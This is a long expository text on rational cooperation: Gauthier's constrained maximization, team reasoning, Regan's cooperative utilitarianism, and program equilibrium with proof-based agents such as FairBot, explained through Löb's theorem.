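Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, stresses that Gauthier therefore didn't prove constrained maximization better in general. Gauthier himself said it wouldn't be advantageous in a world of Fools. He thought most people have enough reasonably just neighbours, and can read one another well enough, for it to benefit them, but he supported this with informal observations rather than measurements. He also expected people to get better at recognising dispositions, which would raise $p$. But an agent that wants to exploit others has just as much reason to get better at looking cooperative.

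The formula also leaves out meetings in which one constrained maximizer recognises the other and cooperates, while the other fails to recognise it and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model. With payoffs of 5 and 0, such a meeting gives the pair an average of 2.5, more than the 1 each would get if both defected. This kind of mistake therefore needn't weaken Gauthier's case.

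Others might also notice a change of mind rather than a disposition. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, assume that a player who decides to defect may give himself away, perhaps because the other senses his guilt. Suppose this happens with probability $\alpha$ and the other then defects too. Switching from cooperation to defection gives an average payoff of $5(1-\alpha) + \alpha = 5 - 4\alpha$, so cooperating is at least as good if $\alpha$ is 1/2 or more. Such a player needs no constraint, since he already expects to do at least as well by cooperating. Capraro and Halpern show that the assumption accounts for many regularities in how people behave in experiments.

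To cooperate only with cooperators, an agent must be able both to recognise defectors and to treat them differently from everyone else. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who have agreed not to take steroids. An athlete who suspects one rival of breaking the agreement can't take steroids against that rival alone, because she would also be defecting on everyone who kept it. Uzan-Milofsky also points out that Gauthier's argument depends on excluding straightforward maximizers from the benefits of cooperation, and that it may be hard or expensive to keep someone from using a road or a lighthouse. The argument works best for agents that deal with one partner at a time and can turn some of them away.

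### Choosing a disposition against another chooser

Gauthier's agent takes everyone else's disposition as given. Franssen objects that this describes a single rational actor who enters a population of rule-followers. He argues that if two rational actors meet and each is choosing a disposition, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

The formula above can illustrate the difficulty. Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$. The choice of dispositions is then itself a game, with these expected payoffs:

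| | Agent 2 is constrained | Agent 2 is straightforward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 is constrained | 2.6, 2.6 | 0.8, 1.8 |
| Agent 1 is straightforward | 1.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Each agent does best to be constrained if the other is constrained and straightforward if the other is straightforward, so the game has the same structure as the Stag Hunt. An agent should choose constraint if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above 1/5, but the game doesn't determine what probability it should assign. This is still an improvement on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier later came to a similar view, deciding that the Prisoner's Dilemma was the wrong starting point and that a theory of rational cooperation has to solve an assurance game, another name for the Stag Hunt.

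Even for perfectly transparent agents, the choice of disposition depends on what the agent holds fixed. Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines two arguments that Gauthier set against each other. The first, the familiar dominance argument applied to dispositions, holds the others' moves fixed. The second holds their dispositions fixed and lets their moves respond, so they will defect on an agent they can see is a straightforward maximizer, and it never gets to exploit anyone. Gauthier accepted the second. Sobel thinks the first is stronger than Gauthier allowed. But if the agents are transparent and respond to what they see, the first argument leaves out the effect of an agent's disposition on the others' moves, which is why dispositions matter.

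Two constrained maximizers who recognise each other may still not know what to do. Each is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, so their dispositions are consistent with both cooperating and with both defecting. People may simply assume that the other will cooperate, but a programmer has to specify how an agent chooses when each agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

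### From having the disposition to acting on it

Now suppose the agents move in turn. Agent 1 sees that agent 2 is a constrained maximizer, so it cooperates. Agent 2 can now cooperate and get 3, or defect and get 5. Its disposition has already led agent 1 to cooperate, and agent 1 can't take back its move, so it is unclear why agent 2 should cooperate too.

Gauthier argued that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, "then surely her choices are also rational". Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this the Inheritance Principle, because on this view acts inherit their rationality from the disposition that produces them. Most criticism of *Morals by Agreement* as a theory of rationality concerns this step.

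Parfit rejected the inference that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He agreed that, under the Self-interest Theory, it may be rational for someone to acquire a disposition to act against his own interest. But acquiring a disposition and acting on it are separate acts, so under the same theory the first can be rational and the second irrational without contradiction. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is not.

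A defender of Gauthier can reply that the drug destroys the man's ability to deliberate, while a constrained maximizer deliberates perfectly well. Gauthier insisted that his argument doesn't rely on any weakness in the agent's reasoning. He thought a fully rational agent can reflect on its standard for making choices and replace it with a better one. If it has replaced "do what benefits me most now" with "keep to fair arrangements with those who keep to them", its reasoning now supports cooperating.

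Darwall traces the dispute to a difference about where a theory of rationality should start. Parfit starts from an aim, such as making one's life go as well as possible, and uses it to judge acts and dispositions separately, so the best disposition may not always produce the best acts. Gauthier starts from what an ideally rational person would be like and derives from that which acts are rational. Consequentialists in ethics face a similar question and usually answer as Parfit does, holding that a good person may have a disposition that sometimes leads her to act wrongly. Darwall also finds a tension in Gauthier's position. Gauthier prefers the constrained disposition because it achieves the agent's aims better, but a critic can apply the same test directly to acts.

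MacIntosh (1989) presses this last point in *Two Gauthiers?*, arguing that if an agent should adopt whichever disposition serves it best, it should become a constrained maximizer before the other agent moves and a straightforward maximizer again afterwards. The constrained disposition attracts cooperation only if the agent can't drop it, so the agent has good reason to want a permanent one. This shows that it is rational to bind oneself to cooperate, but it doesn't show that the later act of cooperating is rational.

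MacIntosh thinks Gauthier has to choose between two accounts of the disposition. It could be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it prefers at the time. The agent's behaviour is then constrained, but hardly voluntary or rational. The disposition could instead be a new preference for cooperating with others who have the same preference. Cooperating is then voluntary and rational, but it is not constrained, because the agent is acting on its preferences.

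MacIntosh favours the second account. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that valued cooperating with a like-minded partner at more than 2 extra units would rather cooperate with that partner than exploit it. Unlike the altruist with a fixed weight on others' payoffs, it would still defect against defectors. But Gauthier denied that he was describing a change of this kind, and wrote that "constrained maximization is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

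Sugden notes that Binmore and others have called Gauthier's account inconsistent with the logic of game theory. He replies that this is true only if payoffs by definition determine what players do in the game itself. He takes payoffs to represent what a person prefers in choices that involve no other rational agent. On this reading, it is an open question whether a rational player in a Prisoner's Dilemma must act on those preferences alone, so Gauthier's claim is coherent, though it may be mistaken.

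In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, the philosopher Edward McClennen defends the move from plan to action in another way. He connects Gauthier's theory with his idea that a rational agent can adopt a plan and carry it out because it is the plan, even if a fresh calculation halfway through would favour something else. In the game where agent 1 moves first, a second agent that recalculates at every step can foresee that it will defect. If agent 1 foresees this too, agent 1 defects and both get 1. The second agent could use a device that forces it to cooperate, but if the device reduces its payoff by 0.5, it gets 2.5. A resolute agent does what it planned without the device and gets 3.

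The objection is that agent 2 still prefers 5 to 3 when its turn comes. McClennen's side can reply that the agent always knew it would have this preference and planned with it in mind, and that nothing unexpected has happened since. An agent that can't act on such plans does worse by its own standards. This is a strong reason to want to be resolute, though Parfit could agree and still deny that this reason makes the later act rational. Gauthier moved towards McClennen. Uzan-Milofsky reports that he had given up several key points of *Morals by Agreement* by 1993 and rebuilt his theory around resolute deliberation. She doubts that the revised theory succeeds, because she expects most people to follow their own interest when it conflicts with mutual advantage.

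An agent's designer can set much of this dispute aside. If the constrained program earns more for its principal than the alternatives, she can install it whether or not its individual moves count as rational. MacIntosh's first account, on which the disposition is just a mechanism, describes ordinary software fairly well, though it sounds odd when applied to a moral person. The dispute matters again if the agent can revise its own rules or reason its way out of them, since it may then drop the disposition as soon as its partner has cooperated.

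### Danielson's programs

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) implemented these dispositions as programs in Prolog, a language for logical inference. He called the programs moral robots and entered them in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they did better than their amoral competitors.

The most successful kind of cooperator wasn't quite Gauthier's. A conditional cooperator cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator also asks whether the other program would cooperate even if it defected, and if so, it defects. It cooperates only when its own cooperation is what secures the other's. With the usual payoffs, and assuming that each program can tell how the others will respond, the row program gets:

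| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The reciprocal cooperator's whole advantage comes from exploiting the unconditional one. Danielson titled one of his chapters "A Moral Monster?", but this exploitation follows naturally from Gauthier's own reasoning. A self-interested agent gives up the chance to exploit others because they won't cooperate otherwise, but an unconditional cooperator cooperates even when exploited.

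Exploiting unconditional cooperators may help protect a population from defectors. Among conditional cooperators, unconditional ones do just as well as everyone else and can become common, which makes the population an easy target for defectors. Reciprocal cooperators keep the number of unconditional cooperators down by exploiting them. But reciprocal cooperators would lose their advantage if conditional cooperators refused to deal with anyone who exploits unconditional cooperators.

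Danielson's tournaments also included Chicken, in which joint defection is the worst outcome for both agents. An agent facing an opponent that is certain to defect does better to give way, so a program that always answers defection with defection hurts itself in Chicken, even if it does well in other games.

*Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a review of the book, argues that games in which the agents move one after the other present the problem of keeping agreements better than simultaneous games do. When both move at once, an agent may defect because it fears the other will. An agent that moves second and knows the other has cooperated can't defect for that reason, so the case isolates the question Gauthier was trying to answer. A tournament can't answer that question with either kind of game, because Danielson's programs carry out whatever rule he gave them. The results can show which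 dispositions earn the most, but not whether an agent that could reconsider would have reason to stick to one.

The review also recommends dilemmas with more than one cooperative outcome. Suppose two agents get 1 each if they fail to cooperate, and there are two ways to cooperate, one giving them 4 and 2 and the other 2 and 4. Both may be willing to cooperate but still fail because each does its part in a different scheme.

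### Agreements nobody made

Gauthier's rule for such cases, minimax relative concession, is to choose the outcome that minimises the largest share of possible gain that any agent gives up. If the agents settle on 4 and 2, the first gives up nothing and the second gives up 2 of the 3 units it could have gained. If they toss a coin between the two schemes, each can expect 3 and gives up only a third of its possible gain, so under this rule they should toss the coin.

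Agents that can't talk beforehand have to work out what they would have agreed to. Gauthier's constrained maximizer keeps to the terms that rational agents would have reached by bargaining, even if no bargaining took place. This requires more than keeping one's word. Almost anyone would agree to shave their head for ten million dollars, but that gives nobody a reason to shave it for free. An agent that never bargained can therefore ask why this hypothetical agreement should bind it when so many others don't. Gauthier answered that keeping to the agreement brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. People who value such an association have a reason to comply, but the Fool may not value it.

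In practice, an agent may have a more ordinary reason to comply if its likely partners expect those terms and turn away agents that reject them. But then the terms depend on what those partners insist on, which may be less fair than Gauthier's rule.

Agents with little to offer are in a worse position. Gauthier used a condition from John Locke to limit the advantages the strong may bargain from. Nobody may improve their own situation by making others worse off than they would have been without the interaction, so a robber can't bargain from the position his robberies gave him. But a self-interested agent has reason to respect this condition only towards those it hopes to cooperate with. If an agent's principal has nothing to offer others, and they can take what he has without losing a partner they value, constrained maximizers have no more reason to spare him than straightforward maximizers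 do.

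## The case for reasoning as a member of a group

In the game Hi-Lo, players get 2 each if they both choose High and 1 each if they both choose Low, and people find it easy to play. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) describes an experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley had 56 Dutch students play two such games for money. High paid ten times as much as Low in one game and a ninth more in the other, and 54 students chose High in each. Yet an agent that looks for its best response to the other player's choice can't work out by reasoning that it should choose High.

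### Why best responses don't settle Hi-Lo

Suppose both agents are rational, both know the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows all this. Agent 1 should pick High if it thinks agent 2 will do so with a probability above 1/3. To predict agent 2's choice, agent 1 considers the problem from agent 2's position. The same rule applies there, so agent 2 should pick High if it thinks agent 1 is likely enough to. Agent 1 therefore needs to know what agent 2 expects of agent 1, which depends on what agent 2 thinks agent 1 expects, and so on. The recommendation to pick High remains conditional at every step. The same reasoning applies equally to Low, except that the probability has to be above 2/3.

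Both agents prefer High-High, but this does not settle what a best responder should do, because the preference is over pairs of moves and each agent chooses only one move in the pair. Agent 1 could assume that its partner picks at random, in which case High is worth 1 on average and Low 0.5. But a rational partner has no reason to pick at random. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to explain such a simple choice by supposing that someone's reasoning is imperfect.

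David Hodgson noticed the problem in 1967 while comparing two kinds of utilitarian. An act utilitarian does whatever has the best consequences given what everyone else does, while a rule utilitarian follows the rule that would have the best consequences if everyone followed it. Hodgson used Hi-Lo to argue that rule utilitarianism doesn't reduce to act utilitarianism, though many philosophers thought it did. Two act utilitarians have no more reason to pick High than two selfish players have, whereas two rule utilitarians would both pick it because the best rule is to pick High.

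Sugden retells the argument with two footballers. One can pass left or right, and the other can run left or right. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 per cent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. The day before the match, their coach tells them both to go right, because that gives the team its best chance. The first player objects that right is a good move only if his teammate goes right too, and that the coach hasn't given his teammate a reason either. The coach is answering "What should we do?", but the player wants to know what he should do, given what he expects his teammate to do.

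### Schelling's clues and Gauthier's principle

The economist Thomas Schelling studied games in which the ways of matching are equally good. Gauthier later gave the example of a woman travelling from Leicester to London in 1910, whose friend has agreed to meet her train. Two trains arrive at the same time at different stations, and neither person minds which station they use. If they consider only the payoffs, they can only guess, and they meet half the time. But both know that the Midland Railway carries more passengers on this route, and if each takes that as the obvious clue, they meet for certain.

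Schelling called such an option a focal point and thought it rational to use one, since "some rule must be used if success is to exceed coincidence". He held that players who follow a theory of rational play should do at least as well as people who play without one.

Gauthier wanted to keep the orthodox view that rational players maximise their own utility and use only the payoffs. In 1975 he added a Principle of Coordination: if one equilibrium is at least as good for everyone as any other, and better for someone, each player should do their part in it. This selects High in Hi-Lo. For the trains, he had the two people redescribe their options as seeking the salient station or ignoring salience and picking at random. With a payoff of 5 for meeting, the game becomes:

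| | Friend seeks salience | Friend ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traveller seeks salience | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Traveller ignores it | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Now there is a single best equilibrium, so the principle applies. The economist Michael Bacharach later developed a similar idea. In one of his puzzles, two people must mark the same shape among nine triangles and a circle. Someone who can't tell the triangles apart can mark a shape at random, mark a triangle at random, or mark the circle. If both people choose the same option, they match with a probability of 1/10, 1/9 or 1 respectively, so they are playing a kind of Hi-Lo.

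Sugden accepts that Gauthier's principle is consistent with best responses, but denies that it follows from them. Doing one's part in the best equilibrium is a best response only if the other player does the same, and individual rationality gives no reason to expect that. Sugden is also puzzled that Gauthier didn't use constrained maximization here, since a constrained maximizer already treats its move as part of a joint strategy.

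### Asking what we should do

Team reasoning takes the coach's question at face value. Gold and Sugden set it out as a pattern of inference:

1. I am a member of the group S.
2. Everyone in S identifies with S, which means that they think of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. Everyone in S wants the group's payoff, U, to be as high as possible.
4. One combination of moves, A, gives a higher U than any other.
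5. So I should do my part in A.

The second, third and fourth premises must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone in S knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. In Hi-Lo, U is naturally the payoff that both players receive. High-High is then the best combination, so each player should pick High.

The conclusion isn't conditional on the partner picking High, so the regress never starts. The player still has reason to expect the partner to pick High, because the same premises lead the partner to the same conclusion and both can work this out. Agents with common rationality also pick High, but they do so because they assume that their partner uses the same procedure.

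In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a group that counts both members equally does best when both cooperate, so team reasoners cooperate. An individual reasoner concludes "I should defect", while a team reasoner concludes "we should not both defect". Gold and Sugden trace the conflict to the premises, since the individual reasoner assumes that "I" am the agent and the team reasoner assumes that "we" are. Team reasoning in a group of one is ordinary individual reasoning, so they see no ground for calling only one of them valid.

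### How an individual comes to think as "we"

Bacharach thought people don't choose whether to reason as a team. Whether they do depends on how they frame the situation, just as one can see the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit. Hi-Lo normally prompts people to think as "we". The Prisoner's Dilemma does so less reliably, because it may occur to a player that the other could double-cross her. This would explain why many people find it obvious that a rational player cooperates, while many others find it obvious that she defects.

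In Sugden's version, a person may endorse team reasoning, but rationality doesn't require it, because an account of the best means to an end presupposes an agent with an end. Endorsement takes effect only once the person has assurance, meaning reason to believe that the others endorse team reasoning and will act on it. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. Assurance can come from public commitments or from experience, such as finding that strangers give directions when asked.

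The philosopher Susan Hurley proposed that a person should choose whichever unit of agency, herself or a group, best achieves her own goals. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, see a difficulty for any approach that starts from the individual's goals, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma a person achieves her own goals better by deserting the group. They also quote Bardsley's point that someone who asks herself whether to think as "I" or "we" is already thinking as "I".

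### When some members may not take part

Suppose each player thinks as "we" with probability $\omega$ and otherwise defects. Those who think as "we" know $\omega$ but can't tell whether their partner also thinks this way. Bacharach has them choose the best plan for whoever turns out to be a member, given that everyone else defects.

Gold and Sugden use a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0 and take the average payoff as the group's aim. The group gets 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one cooperates. If the plan is for members to cooperate, the group can expect

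$$8\omega^2 + 2 \cdot 5\,\omega(1-\omega) + 6(1-\omega)^2 = 6 - 2\omega + 4\omega^2.$$

If the plan is for both players to defect, the group gets 6. A plan for only one player to cooperate yields $6 - \omega$, which is never better than 6. The best plan is therefore for both players to cooperate when $4\omega^2 \ge 2\omega$, or $\omega \ge 1/2$.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best plan for any positive $\omega$ is for both players to cooperate. When one player exploits the other, their average payoff is now 2.5, compared with 1 from joint defection. The cooperative plan yields $1 + 3\omega - \omega^2$, which is more than the 1 from joint defection and more than the yield from a plan for only one player to cooperate. A team reasoner therefore cooperates even with a partner that is almost certain to defect, as would an agent that puts a weight of $w = 1$ on the other's payoff.

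Members can lose by following the cooperative plan. In the first game, a member can expect $8\omega$ under the plan and 6 if everyone defects, so members are worse off when $\omega$ is below 3/4. When $\omega$ is between 1/2 and 3/4, the plan raises the average payoff only because the defectors gain more than the members lose. Sugden's assurance condition addresses this problem. His team reasoner is ready to do her part in pursuing the group's objective, but needn't want to pursue it if the others don't reciprocate.

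### Regan's cooperators

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, had asked how utilitarians should act when some people won't join in. His two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and these are the total values of the outcomes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, each has done what act utilitarianism requires, since pushing alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0. So each agent can choose correctly as an individual while the group still ends up with the worse pattern. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that well-meaning agents who knew each other to be rational would choose the best outcome. Regan agrees that they should obviously push, but denies that act utilitarianism makes this obvious. A rule that each agent should do its part in the pattern that is best for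 everyone doesn't solve the problem either, because Whiff would then push even when Poof doesn't.

Regan wanted a theory to be adaptable, meaning that the agents who follow it, however many there are, produce the best results they can together, given what the rest do. He proved that no theory can be adaptable if all it does is tell each agent which act to perform. To see why in the button example, suppose such a theory judges each agent's act by what both agents do, and always gives each agent at least one right act. If neither pushes, they can't both have acted rightly, since two followers of an adaptable theory would have reached 10. So at least one of them, say Whiff, should have pushed even though Poof didn't. But if Whiff pushes and Poof doesn't, the total is 0. Either way, the theory's followers could have done better, because Whiff could have secured 6 by not pushing if Poof isn't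 following the theory, and the two could have reached 10 together if Poof is.

Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore prescribes a way of deciding:

1. Be willing to do your part in a joint plan with whoever else is willing.
2. Identify the others who are willing, who understand the situation, and who have correctly identified the willing themselves.
3. Find out how everyone else is behaving, or how they would respond.
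4. Find the best plan for the willing, given the behaviour of the rest.
5. Do your part in it.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps correctly, both push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff holds back and secures 6. Unlike a constrained maximizer, Regan's cooperator doesn't refuse to cooperate with others just because they defect. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it cooperates even with a known defector, because that makes the total 5 instead of 2.

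Most of the difficulty is in the second step. If Whiff and Poof are both willing to cooperate but each thinks the other isn't, neither pushes and the outcome is again worth 6. Whiff also has to consider what Poof believes about Whiff, what Poof thinks Whiff believes about Poof, and so on without end. Regan thinks agents need only be right about the first few levels and hold no false beliefs about the later ones.

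Another possible objection is that Whiff can't identify Poof as a cooperator without already knowing that Poof will push, in which case act utilitarianism would have told Whiff to push anyway. Regan answers that Whiff needs to know only that Poof will act on whatever plan he concludes is best. Regan gives a detailed procedure to show that this isn't circular, but admits that the procedure would be very hard to apply in most cases.

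### Whose group, and what it wants

Regan takes the aim from utilitarianism and would have each cooperator pursue the good of everyone. Karpus and Gold point out that a fixed moral goal turns team reasoning into a theory of moral choice, which many of its supporters don't intend. But without such a goal, team reasoning doesn't specify who belongs to the group or what the group wants. For example, the three telephone carriers that bid for a call could reason as a team and keep their prices high.

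Bacharach required at least that the group prefer any outcome that is better for some members and worse for none. To rank the remaining outcomes, he and others have often used the average payoff. Karpus and Gold show what can go wrong with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one agent has more to gain by defecting:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
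| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The highest average payoff is 2.5, which the agents reach when agent 1 defects and agent 2 cooperates. Under this plan agent 2 gets 0, although it could guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Taking the average also requires measuring both agents' utilities on a common scale.

Sugden later proposed that a team should aim for mutual benefit. An outcome passes his test if it gives every member more than their security level and needs every member's participation. In the dilemma above, only joint cooperation passes. In Hi-Lo, however, both High-High and Low-Low pass, so the test alone doesn't solve the game that gave rise to the theory. Jurgis Karpus and Mantas Radzvilas suggest choosing the outcome with the most mutual benefit. They put each member's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 100 and measure mutual benefit by the gain of the member who gains least. This rule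 selects High-High in Hi-Lo and joint cooperation in the dilemma.

### Experiments

Almost any theory predicts that people will pick High in Hi-Lo, so experimenters have looked for games in which team reasoning makes a distinctive prediction. Bardsley and colleagues used one with four options, in which matching on any of three that looked alike paid 10 each and matching on the fourth paid 9. Someone who expects their partner to choose at random should pick a 10, which is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 2.25 for the 9. Team reasoners should pick the 9, because they can be sure of matching on it, whereas they would match on a 10 only a third of the time, for an average of about 3.3.

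Karpus and Gold report that the results in Amsterdam favoured team reasoning and those in Nottingham favoured the rival theory. The experimenters suspected that the other tasks had affected the players. The Amsterdam tasks involved picking the odd one out, while those in Nottingham left more room for picking favourites.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden found that team reasoning predicted the most common choice in seven of eleven games with three options. When two options paid 9 to one player and 10 to the other, and the third paid 9 to both, 74 per cent of players chose the third. When the first two paid 10 to both players, only 18 per cent chose the third, though it was the only option they could be sure of matching on. People may want what is best for the pair without working out which option gives them the best chance of getting it.

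### Changing the payoffs instead

Binmore called the case for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game" because he thought any concern for the pair belongs in the players' payoffs. This approach works when the original payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If each player wants the highest average payoff, cooperating is better whatever the other does, so neither needs to reason as a member of a group.

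Having each player maximize the players' average payoff doesn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma with Gold and Sugden's payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0. The average is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 otherwise, so each player should cooperate only if the other is at least 1/4 likely to cooperate. The game becomes a version of Hi-Lo, and the regress returns because each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of them.

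The usual ways of changing payoffs do not change the problem players face in Hi-Lo. Caring about the other player or disliking inequality makes no difference, because both players always receive the same amount. The economist Matthew Rabin proposed that people like to return kindness, but Low-Low remains an equilibrium because each player is already doing the other as much good as possible given the other's move. A theorist could make High dominant by adding a bonus of more than 1 for picking it, but would first have to know that High was the move to reward.

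## The case for programs that cooperate when they can check each other

Two self-interested agents can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma with unchanged payoffs if each agent's program can read the other's before it moves. Their designers then choose programs instead of moves. A designer who cares only about her own agent's payoff can have good reason to submit a program that cooperates under certain conditions, because the other program may defect if it reads that hers always defects.

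Gauthier's constrained maximizers also needed to see one another's dispositions, which people can do only roughly. Software can be inspected more directly. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities. The charity could publish the source code that makes these decisions.

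### Program equilibrium

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns a move. If $p_1(p_2)$ is the move that program $p_1$ makes after reading $p_2$, player $i$'s payoff is

$$U_i(p_1, p_2) = u_i\big(p_1(p_2),\, p_2(p_1)\big).$$

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs, one submitted by each player, such that neither player would gain by changing only their own. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, but Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) had already studied games of this kind. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that all four described the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

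If both players submit this program, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

Cooperating in this way is consistent with individual rationality. Each designer treats the other's program as fixed, but the move that program makes depends on the program she submits. Always defecting therefore isn't a dominant strategy, since it earns 1 against the copy-checking program, while another copy of that program earns 3. Gauthier's critics asked why an agent should keep its side of the bargain once its partner has cooperated. That question doesn't arise here, because designers can't change their programs after submitting them.

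*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that as early as 1987 Binmore considered players who exchange their code, and still rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. A defender of program equilibrium can agree that defecting is right when players choose moves, but argue that designers of artificial agents will often be choosing programs instead.

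Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for these games. If the players can reach a combination of payoffs with independently randomised moves, and it gives each player at least the level to which the others can hold it, then some program equilibrium produces those payoffs. In the proof, each program checks whether the others are the expected ones. If they are, it plays its part in producing those payoffs, and if one isn't, it helps hold that player down. The threat works as it does in a repeated game, except that the programs detect a deviation by reading code instead of watching earlier rounds.

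### The trouble with exact copies

The copy-checking program is brittle. One designer may write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs follow the same rule but defect on each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that even a difference in a code comment has this effect. Designers who can talk beforehand may agree on one text, but this is much harder for people who write complicated programs independently and at different times.

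A designer could add a list of other approved programs, but she would have to choose them in advance. Checking for superficial signs of cooperation is worse. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries checked the opponent's code for particular words, and the winner included those words but defected.

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. The obvious way to find out is to run the other program, but if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever returns a move.

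### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program based on unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can describe programs because any program can be encoded as a number.

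FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates, as long as the axioms prove only true statements.

When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, though this outcome is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. It seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen in a version of this case. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 per cent predicted defection.

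The reason is a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955.

**Löb's theorem.** If a proof system can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true", then it can prove $S$.

Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let $B$ be the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of $B$. So if $B$ is provable, $A$ is true.
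2. Likewise, if $A$ is provable, $B$ is true.
3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would contain a proof of each. So if "$A$ and $B$" is provable, "$A$ and $B$" is true.
4. These steps use only the two programs' code, so the proof system can carry them out itself. It can therefore prove the conditional statement in step 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "$A$ and $B$". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

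The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, or even the same programming language.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. It uses a self-referential sentence $L$ that means "if $L$ is provable, then $S$". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.

1. Suppose $L$ is provable. The system can then also prove that $L$ is provable, since it can check the proof. Combining this with the meaning of $L$, it can prove $S$.
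2. So if $L$ is provable, $S$ is provable. By the theorem's assumption, $S$ is then true.
3. Therefore, if $L$ is provable, $S$ is true. But this is exactly what $L$ means, so the system has now proved $L$.
4. Since $L$ is provable, the system can prove $S$ by step 1.

The circular reasoning favours cooperation only because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation. Critch and colleagues also studied a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. They call it CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", and call their version of FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Two CUPODs defect against each other, because Löb's theorem implies that each can prove the other will defect. This happens even though CUPOD seems nicer than DUPOC, since it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

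A real program can't search forever, so DUPOC and CUPOD consider only proofs up to a certain length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches. The results above hold if the limit is high enough. If it is too low, the programs fail to prove even obvious facts. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof that the other program will defect is longer than that.

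### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD and CUPOD would cooperate, but they couldn't prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

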